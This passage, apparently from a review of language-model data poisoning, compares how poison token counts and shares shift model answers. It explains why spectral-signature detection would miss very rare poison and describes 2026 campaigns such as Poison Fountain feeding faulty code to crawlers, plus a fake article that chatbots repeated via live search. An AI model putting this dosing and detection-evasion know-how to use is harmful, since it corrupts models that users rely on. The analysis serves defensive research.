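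The results after pretraining are also better explained by the number of poisoned tokens than by their share of the data. All the models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same share a larger model received more poison. The smallest model, with 0.01 per cent poison, was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The largest, with 0.001 per cent, was trained on about 520,000 and shifted by 11.2 points. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 18.7 points. Clean text often mentions the companies concerned, so it could in principle have counteracted the poison, but it seldom answers the same questions about which of the two is better.

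Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the main text of a page and flag comments that appear between one crawl and the next. These checks use information about where the text came from, which is valuable when the poison is this rare. Spectral signatures, which look for the variance that poison adds, would have little to detect. At a share of 0.00016 per cent, even forgeries 20 standard deviations away would add only 0.0006 to a variance of 1.

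### Poisoning campaigns in 2026

Several groups have openly set out to poison language models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that began in January and asks website owners to feed faulty computer code to the crawlers that collect training data. Its members write on the project's website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they regard as a threat to humanity. An anonymous source told *The Register* that the members work for major American AI companies. Landymore notes that it is unclear how many sites will take part and whether companies can easily filter the material out.

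The project aims at general damage, so Halder and colleagues' law is a better guide to its chance of success than Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents. In a collection of ten trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent is ten billion tokens, all of which would have to get past the filters. Faulty code may do more harm per token than gibberish, particularly to a model's ability to write code, but neither group tested faulty code.

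AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit community for data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August. Its example of a success is that misinformation groups once got the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to state falsely that President Trump had died of rabies. This shows an effect on a summary of search results, but not that anyone had changed a trained model.

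*Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on Schneier on Security, describes a technology journalist who published an invented article ranking himself first among his colleagues at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Pretraining a new model takes far longer than that, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the article through a live web search and read it as part of their input. That would make this an attack at test time, despite the post's title.
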